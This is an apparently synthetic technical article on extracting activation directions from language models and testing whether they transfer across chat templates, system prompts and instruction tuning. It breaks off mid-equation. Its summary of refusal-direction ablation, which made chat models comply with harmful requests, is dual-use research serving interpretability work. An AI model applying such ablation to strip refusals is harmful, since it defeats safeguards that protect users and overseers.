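# How chat templates, system prompts and instruction tuning change the directions extracted from a language model's activations

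## Activation directions, chat templates and system prompts

An activation direction is a direction in a language model's internal vector space that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour, such as the truth of a statement or the refusal of a request. They find one by running the model on contrasting sets of text and comparing its internal vectors. They use the direction to monitor the model or change its behaviour without retraining it.

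A chat model receives more text than the user typed. Software wraps each message in a fixed pattern of markers and role labels, called the chat template, and application developers often put instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. Both change the model's input, so both can change the direction extracted from its activations. A refusal direction extracted from templated requests with no system prompt may behave differently in a product whose system prompt runs to several pages. A truth direction extracted from sentences with no template may or may not carry over to a dialogue. It is also uncertain whether directions carry over between a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned model that a developer trains from it to follow instructions and hold conversations.

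### From activations to a direction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: attention carries information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector that came in, so the vector at any position is a running sum, known as the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out some details, one layer then does this:

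$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at token $i$ and layer $l$. A 20-token prompt in Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, produces 640 activations, each a list of several thousand numbers. Extracting a direction therefore requires choosing a layer and a token, which is called the read position.

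The search for directions rests on an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, that models encode meaningful concepts as directions in this space. Its early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The commonest way to find a direction in a language model uses the same kind of subtraction. Let $D_+$ be a set of texts with some property and $D_-$ a set without it. The difference in means is

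$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{t \in D_+} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{t \in D_-} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

To find a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed one vector for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and 5 such tokens, which gives 160 candidates. They chose one candidate by its effects on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions.

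The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, so if the harmful prompts are also longer, the vector includes that difference in length. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, point out that two sets can also differ in the spread of their activations, which a difference of averages cannot capture. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes one method that takes the first principal component of many paired differences, and another that uses the outputs of single attention heads instead of the residual stream.

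Once researchers have a vector $r$, and its version of length one, $\hat r$, they can do three things with it.

A probe projects an activation $x$ onto the direction $\hat r$ to get a score, $\hat r^{\top} x$. If the score is above a threshold, the probe classifies the text as having the property the direction represents, such as being true or harmful.

Steering adds a multiple of the vector $r$ to the activation $x$ while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha r$, where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the concept and a negative one away from it. Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector at full length while models processed harmless requests. Gemma 7B then refused to give the health benefits of yoga, with a response that included the claim that yoga could be dangerous.

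Ablation removes the component of the activation $x$ along the direction $\hat r$, giving $x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$. In the same study, ablation made 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters comply with harmful requests they normally refuse.

Ablation needs only the direction $\hat r$, while steering also needs a suitable strength and a probe also needs a threshold. Either number can become unsuitable under new conditions even if the direction is still good. Extraction and use already differ within the refusal experiment, where Arditi and colleagues read the vector at one token and one layer, but added it at every token and ablated it at every token and every layer.

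### One request in four forms

The table gives the position of every token when the request "Name three rivers." stands alone, when it sits in a chat template, when the system prompt "Answer briefly." comes first, and when the template already contains the opening of a reply, "Sure,". It assumes that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the request into four tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The template follows the pattern that Arditi and colleagues list for the Qwen and Yi chat models.

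| Part | Token | Bare text | Template | Template and system prompt | Template and opening of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System block | marker that opens a turn | – | – | 1 | – |
| System block | the label "system" | – | – | 2 | – |
| System block | line break | – | – | 3 | – |
| System block | Answer | – | – | 4 | – |
| System block | briefly | – | – | 5 | – |
| System block | full stop | – | – | 6 | – |
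| System block | marker that closes a turn | – | – | 7 | – |
| System block | line break | – | – | 8 | – |
| User header | marker that opens a turn | – | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| User header | the label "user" | – | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| User header | line break | – | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Request | Name | 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Request | three | 2 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Request | rivers | 3 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Request | full stop | 4 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
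| **Post-instruction** | marker that closes a turn | – | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| **Post-instruction** | line break | – | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| **Post-instruction** | marker that opens a turn | – | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| **Post-instruction** | the label "assistant" | – | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| **Post-instruction** | line break | – | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Reply | Sure | – | – | – | 13 |
| Reply | comma | – | – | – | 14 |

The five post-instruction tokens come between the end of the user's message and the first token of the reply. They differ between model families. Gemma has the label "model" where Qwen has "assistant", and Llama-2 has little more than a marker that closes the instruction. "The last token of the prompt" therefore refers to a different token in different models.

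The fourth form occurs whenever someone reads activations from a reply. Akar, for instance, took a direction for "answer in German" from the second-to-last token of finished answers. The form also occurs in prefilling, where a researcher writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documents an option for prefilling in Transformers, a library many researchers use to run open models. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* shows how to place "The answer is:" after the assistant label in benchmark runs.

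### What earlier tokens can change and later ones cannot

The subscript $1{:}i$ in the attention formula means that attention is causal: attention at position $i$ uses only the vectors at positions 1 to $i$. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token. Each layer computes the new vector at position $i$ from the vectors at positions 1 to $i$, so if those depend only on tokens up to their own positions, the new vector depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The activation at position $i$ is therefore a function of tokens 1 to $i$ at every layer.

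The second and fourth prompts in the table have the same first twelve tokens, so they have the same activations at those positions at every layer. The opening of a reply cannot change these earlier activations, but the system prompt comes first and can change every activation after it, in the request, the post-instruction tokens and the reply. Experiments are needed to determine how much it changes them.

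When the same request is given as bare text and inside a chat template, only the template's three user-header tokens can change the activation at the request's full stop, because the post-instruction tokens come after it. A researcher who reads both prompts at that full stop therefore measures the effect of the header alone. If she reads the bare prompt at the full stop and the templated prompt at its final line break, she changes both the preceding text and the read position, and a difference between the two directions could come from either.

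The template's final line break is the same token after every request, harmful or harmless, so any difference between the two sets of activations there must come from earlier positions through attention. In bare text, the last token may vary, for example between a question mark and a full stop, and this variation can affect the direction. Arditi and colleagues looked at the post-instruction tokens because they are also the last ones before the model begins its answer. The best position among these tokens differed between the models they tested.

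A system prompt can shift the activations a lot without changing the extracted direction. If it adds the same vector $c$ to every activation at the read position, then $c$ cancels in the subtraction, since $(\mu_+ + c) - (\mu_- + c) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two means. Every probe score still shifts by $\hat r^{\top} c$, so an old threshold may now put all texts on one side. The difference in means changes only when the system prompt affects the two sets differently on average, as one might expect from an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

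### Settings that change the prompt unnoticed

All this presumes that the researcher knows which tokens went in. Often software has added some.

Some templates insert a system prompt when the user supplies none. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) quotes the default for the Qwen2.5 series: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." A researcher who runs Qwen2.5 without supplying a system prompt may think the model has none, but her experiment belongs in the third numbered column of the table. Qwen3 and the reasoning model QwQ don't have this default, so the same code produces a different kind of prompt when someone switches from Qwen2.5 to either of them.

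Qwen3.8, from August 2026, also inserts text into the prompt, in this case to control how long the model should reason before it answers. The setting can be low, medium or xhigh, and xhigh is the default according to Qwen's documentation, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 27B Cold Fusion GAIN V1.1 NM DAU NEO MAX MTP GGUF*, a page about a modified version of the model, reproduces the template code, in which the text for xhigh begins "Reasoning effort is set to xhigh. Please think carefully through the task". *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a community version of the template, places the official instruction in the system block. According to a proposed fix on Qwen's own model repository, low and xhigh both add an instruction, but medium does not. Anyone who keeps the default therefore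 extracts a direction under a system-level instruction they didn't write.

A templated prompt can accidentally get two start-of-text tokens. Many models expect one, and Hugging Face says that templates should already include it. If a program renders the template as text and then tokenizes it with default settings, the tokenizer may add another. irvingjr reports such a case in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* and traces it to the option that adds special tokens. Switching that option off or letting the template function do the tokenizing fixes the problem. The extra token can alter the activations at every position after it. It can also spoil a comparison between templated and bare text, because the templated prompt has two start tokens and the bare prompt has one.

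Hugging Face's generation prompt setting controls whether the template ends with the tokens that open the assistant's turn. With the setting off, the table's second prompt loses its last three tokens, so code that reads the last token will read a different one without raising an error.

Reasoning models add tokens here too, because they write intermediate reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before the answer. QwQ's template opens such a block in every reply. Hugging Face explains that Qwen3's template inserts an empty block when the user turns reasoning off. FriendliAI's *The empty-think marker* describes the same practice for Qwen3.6, and the community template for Qwen3.8 follows it. An empty block comes after the message, so it cannot change the message's activations, but it lengthens the post-instruction stretch and gives the prompt a new last token. In the Qwen3.8 code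 that Interfaze reproduces, the effort instruction appears only when reasoning is on, so turning reasoning off at the default level also removes a sentence before the message.

A researcher can also prefill the reasoning block. Hugging Face notes that prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open, whereas prefilling the answer closes it. In longer conversations, the template determines how much reasoning from earlier turns is kept. Qwen3's template strips most of it, while Qwen3.8 keeps it by default, so it precedes the newest message and can affect all of that message's activations. Reasoning can also be long enough to put the start of the reply and the start of the answer at very distant read positions. One of Willison's requests for a drawing used 22,276 reasoning tokens at the default setting.

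Researchers can see all of these additions by decoding the final token sequence into text, with its special markers visible, and reading it before they record any activations.

### Three comparisons

Studies test whether a direction survives a change of conditions by comparing text with and without a chat template, one system prompt with another, or a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Changing the system prompt leaves the request and the post-instruction tokens the same, so a researcher can read activations at the same token in both cases. Adding a template changes the text before the request and the choice of positions at which to read activations. Instruction tuning changes the model's weights, so activations can differ even when every token is identical.

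No input is neutral for this last comparison. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but use different markers, as Hugging Face shows, so the base model has no single chat format. If a researcher gives the base model one descendant's template, it may have learned little about the template's markers in pretraining. If she gives both models bare text, the tuned model is working outside the format it was trained on. If she gives each model its customary format, the template varies along with the weights. The two models' vectors usually have the same number of entries, so she can compute a cosine similarity between their directions in any of these set-ups, but what it measures depends on the set-up.

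## How to test whether two directions are the same

A researcher who has extracted a refusal direction under two conditions can compare the results in three ways. She can measure the angle between the two vectors, which takes a single line of code but is the weakest guide to what a direction will do. She can use the direction from one condition as a probe in the other and see how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Or she can steer with that direction or ablate it in the other condition and see how much the model's behaviour changes, which requires generating and grading text.

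### Shift and interaction

A new condition changes activations in a way that is partly the same for every text and partly different from text to text. Let $h_0(t)$ be the activation for the bare text $t$, and $h_c(t)$ the activation at the same token under condition $c$, for instance with a system prompt. Then

$$h_c(t) = h_0(t) + s_c + g_c(t)$$

The shift $s_c$ is the average change over all texts in $D_+$ and $D_-$. The interaction $g_c(t)$ is whatever further change text $t$ undergoes. The equation assumes nothing about the model, because $g_c(t)$ takes up everything that the shift leaves over. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

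$$r_c = r_0 + \big(\bar g_c^{\,+} - \bar g_c^{\,-}\big)$$

where $\bar g_c^{\,+}$ and $\bar g_c^{\,-}$ are the mean interactions in the two sets. The shift cancels, as any constant does in a difference in means. If the term in brackets lies along $r_0$, the vector becomes longer or shorter and keeps its direction. If some of it lies at right angles to $r_0$, the direction rotates.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that activations for harmless requests average $(0,0)$ in bare text and those for harmful requests average $(4,0)$, so the difference is $(4,0)$. A system prompt that adds $(3,2)$ to every activation moves the averages to $(3,2)$ and $(7,2)$ but leaves the difference at $(4,0)$. If the prompt also adds $(0,3)$ to the harmful activations only, their average becomes $(7,5)$ and the difference becomes $(4,3)$, about 37 degrees from the original direction.

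The shift can make an old probe's threshold useless, but only the interaction can change which of two texts the probe scores higher.

Comparing raw activations is a poor way to compare directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) covers prompts that models refuse for lack of knowledge and prompts that they refuse on safety grounds, each with matched controls. In all six models and at every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than the activations for the two kinds of control. But the refusal directions, computed as activations on refused prompts minus activations on controls, agreed closely. At the layer where they agreed best, their projection onto a common direction reached 0.92 to 0.95.

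### What counts as a high cosine

The cosine similarity of two directions is

$$\cos(r_a, r_b) = \frac{r_a^{\top} r_b}{\lVert r_a\rVert\,\lVert r_b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. For example, the cosine similarity of $(4,0)$ and $(4,3)$ is 0.8.

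In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. The squared components of a random vector of length one in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. The vector's cosine with any fixed direction behaves like one of its components, so the cosine's typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for $d = 4096$. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.016 to 0.020 for the models it uses, whose activations have 2,560 to 4,096 entries.

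With $d = 4096$, a cosine of 0.05 is already more than three standard deviations from zero, the expected value for random directions. Exceeding chance is therefore very weak evidence that two directions are the same. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.2, which is far above chance, are still 78 degrees apart.

The bar is also too low because real activations vary far more along some directions than along others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise in two estimated directions, then the typical cosine between two vectors of pure noise is roughly

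$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The typical cosine between two directions that contain only noise equals $1/\sqrt{d}$ only when the noise is equally strong in every dimension. If the noise spreads evenly over just 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.1. A researcher can measure this value for her own data by shuffling the labels. She assigns texts to $D_+$ and $D_-$ at random, computes a difference in means from separate texts in each condition, takes the cosine between the two differences, and repeats this many times.

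### The ceiling that sampling noise sets

Two estimates of the same direction will not have a cosine of 1, because each comes from a limited number of texts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that with 5 to 30 randomly drawn training examples, vectors for the same type of prompt varied so much that the differences between prompt types could not be detected. Repeated draws of 200 to 500 examples gave cosines above 0.99.

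Those figures come from pairs of answers to the same question, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the question's content. Harmful and harmless requests aren't paired this way, so they may need more examples to reach the same stability, and whether they do has to be measured.

For this the researcher splits the texts of one condition at random into two halves, extracts a direction from each half, and takes the cosine between them. Call the average over many such splits $\rho$. If each half gives the true direction plus independent noise, and the noise is nearly at right angles both to the direction and to the noise in the other half, then $\rho$ is about the share of the squared length that belongs to the true direction. The full set has twice as many texts and therefore half the noise variance. Its share, which psychologists who study tests call the reliability, is

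$$R = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The observed cosine between two conditions is approximately the true cosine multiplied by $\sqrt{R_a R_b}$. This factor is the ceiling, the average cosine two identical directions would have with this much noise.

Suppose the split-half cosine is 0.80 in bare text and 0.90 in the chat template. The reliabilities are $1.6/1.8 = 0.89$ and $1.8/1.9 = 0.95$, and the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.89 \times 0.95} = 0.92$. If the observed cosine between the two directions is 0.60, the corrected value is $0.60/0.92$, or about 0.65. The correction reduces the angle from 53 degrees to 49, so noise explains only a small part of the difference between the directions. If the observed cosine were 0.90, noise alone could explain almost all of it.

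This correction requires different texts in the two conditions. If both use the same requests, chance features of those requests, such as an unusual number of chemistry questions among the harmful ones, affect both directions and raise the cosine. In the extreme case, changing the condition only adds the same vector to every activation, and the two estimated directions are identical. The cosine would then be 1 even if the researcher used only five requests, or chose which requests to call harmful by tossing a coin and so never found a refusal direction.

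To avoid this, she can estimate the bare direction from a random half of the requests and the templated direction from the other half. Each estimate then uses half as many texts, so the ceiling in the example is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.90} = 0.85$. If she uses the same requests for both directions, the estimates have much of their noise in common, so a cosine that is low despite the shared noise is strong evidence that the condition rotated the direction.

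### Transfer as a probe

A probe test uses the old direction to score texts under the new condition. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) define it for their case as the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the direction does no better than chance. A value well below 0.5 means the direction still separates the texts, but with its sign reversed.

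A constant shift in the scores can change the accuracy at the old threshold but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. It therefore makes sense to compute the AUROC first and the accuracy second. If the AUROC is as high as that of a probe extracted in the new condition (the native probe) but the accuracy has collapsed, the old direction still separates the texts and only the threshold needs replacing. If the AUROC has fallen while the native probe still does well, the interaction has changed the order of the scores, and a new threshold won't fix that. If the native probe also does badly, the test can't show whether the old direction transfers.

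A high AUROC doesn't mean that the two directions are nearly the same, though. Suppose the activations in each set scatter equally in all directions with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two means lie a distance $\lVert r\rVert$ apart. A probe whose direction has cosine $c$ with $r$ then reaches

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are five standard deviations apart, the native probe scores above 0.999. A direction with a cosine of only 0.6 scores 0.98, and one with a cosine of 0.3 still scores 0.86. On easy test sets, very different directions can all look excellent.

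Bosco and Srinivasan dealt with this problem when they transferred a harm probe from an ordinary transformer to Falcon-Mamba, a model that moves information between tokens by a recurrent update instead of attention. They tested it on harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording and sentence structure, where a classifier that used only surface features scored 0.54. The transferred and native probes both scored 1.00, so this test couldn't distinguish them. The hardest category of prompts, which they had left out when fitting the probes, was more informative. The native probe fell to 0.78 on it and the transferred one to 0.75.

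Being able to read a behaviour from a model's activations also doesn't guarantee that steering can change it. In the same study, a probe separated harmful from benign prompts perfectly in a lightly safety-tuned code model, but amplifying the refusal direction never made that model produce a coherent refusal. The model had little refusal behaviour to amplify. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship in any of their three models between how well a probe could read a behaviour and how well steering could change it, though they compared only four test conditions per model.

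### Transfer by steering or ablation

Steering is the most direct test of whether a direction works in a new condition. The test compares at least four runs in that condition: one with no intervention, one with the native direction (extracted in that condition), one with the transferred direction (extracted elsewhere), and one with a random direction. The native direction's effect indicates how much change is possible, and the random direction's effect indicates how much change comes from disturbing the activations at all. If the transferred direction achieves most of the native direction's effect and the random one achieves little, the direction transfers. Some researchers report the ratio of the transferred effect to the native effect as relative steerability.

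The added vectors should have equal length, or a difference in strength can look like a difference in direction. Researchers also have to check the output for coherence. In one of Bosco and Srinivasan's ablation runs, only 3% of the completions passed a coherence check, and the automated judge had counted much of the broken text as compliance. They left that run out of their evidence.

The same direction can have a different effect under a new condition because the layers after the intervention are not linear. Adding a vector to activations that a long system prompt has already moved may have a stronger effect than it would without the prompt, or hardly any. Ablation has a related problem because it sets the component along the direction to zero for every text. In the two-dimensional example, zero was a typical value for harmless requests in bare text, but the system prompt moved harmless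 requests to 3. Ablation under that prompt would therefore give every request a value that is no longer typical of either kind of request.

An equal effect doesn't prove that two directions are the same. Let $y$ be some measure of the behaviour, for example the model's score for a first word that begins a refusal. A small added vector $v$ changes it by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx \nabla y^{\top} v$$

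where $\nabla y$ is the gradient, the list of how strongly $y$ responds to each dimension. If the behaviour responds only to the first dimension, then $(4,0)$ and $(4,3)$ have the same effect. If it responds only to the second, $(4,3)$ steers the model and $(4,0)$ does nothing, although their cosine is 0.8. And if it responds equally to both dimensions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the same effect at right angles to each other. A low cosine between the refusal directions of a base model and its instruction-tuned version therefore leaves open whether either would work in the other.

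### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the training prompts used to compute a steering vector. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour, such as willingness to have one's goals changed. The prompts differed in whether they began with an instruction, whether they included five worked examples before the question, and whether they ended with the answer letter. For each prompt type and question set, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 plain questions in a single format. They measured how much the vector changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

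On average across the datasets, every type of prompt moved the model towards the intended behaviour, and none was clearly best. But the cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise cannot explain the low values, because repeated samples of this size agreed almost perfectly. The seven types also shared their training questions, which, if anything, should have made the vectors more similar.

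Some of the divergence comes from where the activation was read. When the prompt included the answer letter, the researchers read the activation at that letter. When it didn't, they read it at the last token before the answer, where the model is still computing its answer. Directions from the three prompt types that combined an answer letter with an instruction, examples or both had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 with one another, while those from the types without an answer letter had cosines of 0.32 to 0.44.

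"Similar effects" here means similar averages from an unreliable method. About a third of the test questions moved in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that a low cosine means a failed transfer. A different cosine did predict steering success in this study, as vectors steered better when the differences for individual training examples pointed the same way as their average. But that cosine measures consistency within one condition and doesn't compare conditions.

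Nguyen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted cue towards a wrong answer, such as a remark from a supposed Stanford professor, and steered them to mention the cue in their written reasoning. They built two steering vectors as differences in means, one from the model's own reasoning and one from prewritten text, and two more by optimisation. In Gemma-3 12B, all four raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the optimised vectors were nearly at right angles to the differences in means, with cosines between -0.04 and 0.04.

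The two results come from different sets of questions, so this may not be a stronger counterexample than the one from Braun and colleagues, even though it appears to be. The researchers measured the cosines on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On those questions, the vector from the model's own reasoning raised mentions of the same cue by only 6 points (90% interval ±9). Since the effect may be zero, it isn't surprising that several vectors have comparable effects.

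Their other example has a different weakness. A vector from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, also steered Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was 0.04. But the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10. The layers in between could transform the BBH vector into one much closer to the MMLU vector, and the cosine between the original vectors would not show this. Comparisons between conditions are much easier to interpret when both directions come from the same layer.

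Measuring the effects of two vectors on separate test questions is a good precaution in steering tests. Shared questions can inflate the correlation between the effects, just as shared training texts inflate the cosine between directions. Across all three models in the study, the effects of transferred and native vectors in the same test setting had a correlation of 0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets. The researchers had measured both effects using the same questions and the same unsteered answers, so chance fluctuations raised or lowered them together. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.75. Some of that drop came from having fewer questions, and after correction for it both values were consistent with 1, although the estimate for cues was imprecise.

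### Similar vectors with different effects

Steering can also fail when the cosines between vectors are well above chance. For Qwen-3.5 9B, Nguyen and colleagues found cosines of 0.33 to 0.46 between the vectors from three question sets, at least about twenty times the chance level, but steering had almost no effect on two of the sets.

To compare refusal directions in models with different architectures, Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a linear map from a source model's activation space to a target model's. A random direction sent through this map could reach a cosine of 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction, because the map was biased towards that direction. Compared with a chance level of 0.016, this would have looked like strong evidence that the directions matched. They then used a map that could only rotate. Fitted to raw activations, it gave cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 for two source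 models, and ablating the transferred directions barely changed the target's refusals. When they put all dimensions on a common scale before fitting, the cosine rose to 0.998, and ablation worked about as well as with the target's own direction.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports measurable alignment between activations in three pairs of decoder-only models, but transferring an activation changed the generated text in only one pair. A base model and its instruction-tuned version need no fitted map, so the inflated random cosine is less of a concern for them, but the example of 0.68 with almost no effect is relevant to any comparison.

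In larger collections of comparisons, cosine similarity correlates only weakly with steering effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports 1,176 measurements, across four models, of how a steering vector for one behaviour affects another behaviour. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.29, but only 0.04 when the signs were ignored. The cosine therefore gave some indication of the direction of the effect and practically none of its size. Because these vectors are for different behaviours, the result is only indirect evidence about vectors for the same behaviour under two conditions.

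In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving the opposite of a word, across different wordings of the same task. Each vector is the mean activation over 15 prompts with worked examples minus the mean over 15 prompts without them. The paper's templates are phrasings such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", not chat templates. Eight phrasings give 56 ways to extract a vector under one and use it under another. Across twelve tasks and six models (three base models and their instruction-tuned versions), that makes 4,032 pairs.

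An earlier, smaller study by Nadaf shows how pooling tasks can distort the correlation between cosine and transfer. Across three tasks in the base model of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.572, but within the tasks it was only −0.15, −0.10 and +0.25. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across pooled groups vanishes or reverses inside each group. Vectors for two of the tasks, capitalising a word and reversing the sentiment of a text, hardly worked even under their own phrasing, with accuracies of 0.00 and 0.02, yet they were very similar to one another, probably because they mostly captured formatting. The vectors for opposites worked better, with an accuracy of 0.57, but had lower cosines. Pooling the tasks therefore made it look as if more similar vectors transferred worse. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post that reported these details, partly under a rule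 against text written with a language model, but the later paper gives the same account of the paradox.

In the larger study, the pooled correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13, depending on the model. The task a pair belonged to explained 40% to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more.

Nadaf also counted cases with a cosine above 0.80 and a transfer accuracy below 0.40, and found 4,616 in the Llama base model alone. This number overstates the problem. The model has only 672 pairs of phrasings, so the count must include the same pair at many layers. The accuracy cut-off also ignores how well a vector works under its own phrasing. For three tasks that he treats as working in this model, that accuracy averaged only 0.36, so a vector that did equally well under another phrasing would count as a failure. Dividing the transfer accuracy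 by the accuracy under the vector's own phrasing would avoid this.

Changing the phrasing also caused little failure for the cosine to predict. In the Llama base model, vectors for opposites averaged 0.738 under their own phrasing and 0.744 under others, and most working tasks lost less than 0.10. Success under the old phrasing predicted success under a new one, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. A vector that fails to transfer may never have worked, so the first test should be under the condition it was extracted from.

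## Extracting with or without the chat template, and at which token

Turning on the chat template changes the text before the request. If the code reads activations at the last token, the template also moves the read position from the last token of the request to the last token of the template.

The last content token is the final token of the user's message, and the last template token is the final post-instruction token. A templated prompt contains both, so a researcher can compare the two positions without changing the prompt. Most of the evidence below concerns position, with much less on context.

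### The template as context

At the last content token, the template can act only through the tokens before the request. A shift that these tokens cause in every request cancels in the difference in means, but it can still change the model's behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives an example from the base model of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers measured the average change in the activation at the answer position when eight generic dialogue turns came before a prompt, then removed the turns and added this change instead. At layers 12 and 14, the model gave in to cues in the prompt at rates of 0.53 and 0.62, compared with 0.18 without the intervention. A random direction had no effect. So when a vector extracted from bare text is added in a conversation, the conversation itself may already have changed the model's behaviour, even if it would have yielded the same vector. Eight turns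 are far more context than a three-token header, though, so a template alone may have a much smaller effect.

### What the final token contributes

The last template token is the same for every prompt, so the difference in means at that token is exactly zero before the first layer. Plain-text templates have the same advantage. The template in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) ends with "### Response:", so the last token is always a colon.

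At the last content token, the difference in means can start out as a difference in punctuation. Suppose 60% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones end in a full stop, and all the others end in a question mark. If $F$ and $Q$ are the initial vectors of the two punctuation marks, the difference in means begins as

$$(0.6F + 0.4Q) - (0.2F + 0.8Q) = 0.4\,(F - Q)$$

Each layer adds to this vector, so some of the original difference can persist. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compares steering vectors at each layer with the initial vector of every token in the vocabulary. The steering vectors from early layers closely resembled some token's initial vector in a Llama model, but not in a Qwen model. Researchers who read at the last content token can avoid much of this problem by ending every request with the same punctuation.

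### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

The two positions may represent different concepts even when the punctuation is identical. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the positions in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They took both activations from templated prompts, so the comparison does not measure the template's effect as context.

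The first experiment used requests from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions. All three models refused these requests less often when the post-instruction tokens were deleted and the user header was left in place.

| Model | Refusals with post-instruction tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

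The researchers suggest that the models may not form their refusal signals until they reach the post-instruction tokens. Refusals fell sharply in Llama 3, but the other two models still refused more than 80% of the requests, so these tokens can't be necessary in the prompt. It's unclear what the remaining refusals depend on, because when the prompt stops in the middle of the user's turn, the model may write the missing tokens itself before it replies. It may instead continue the user's message, which the study would have counted as a failure to refuse because it detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

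Ordinary extraction sets cannot separate harmfulness from refusal, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for exceptions, namely harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Llama 3, for instance, declined to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money". At each position and layer, the researchers computed the mean activation $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ of refused harmful requests and the mean activation $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ of accepted harmless ones. An exception with activation $h$ then gets the score

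$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{acc}})$$

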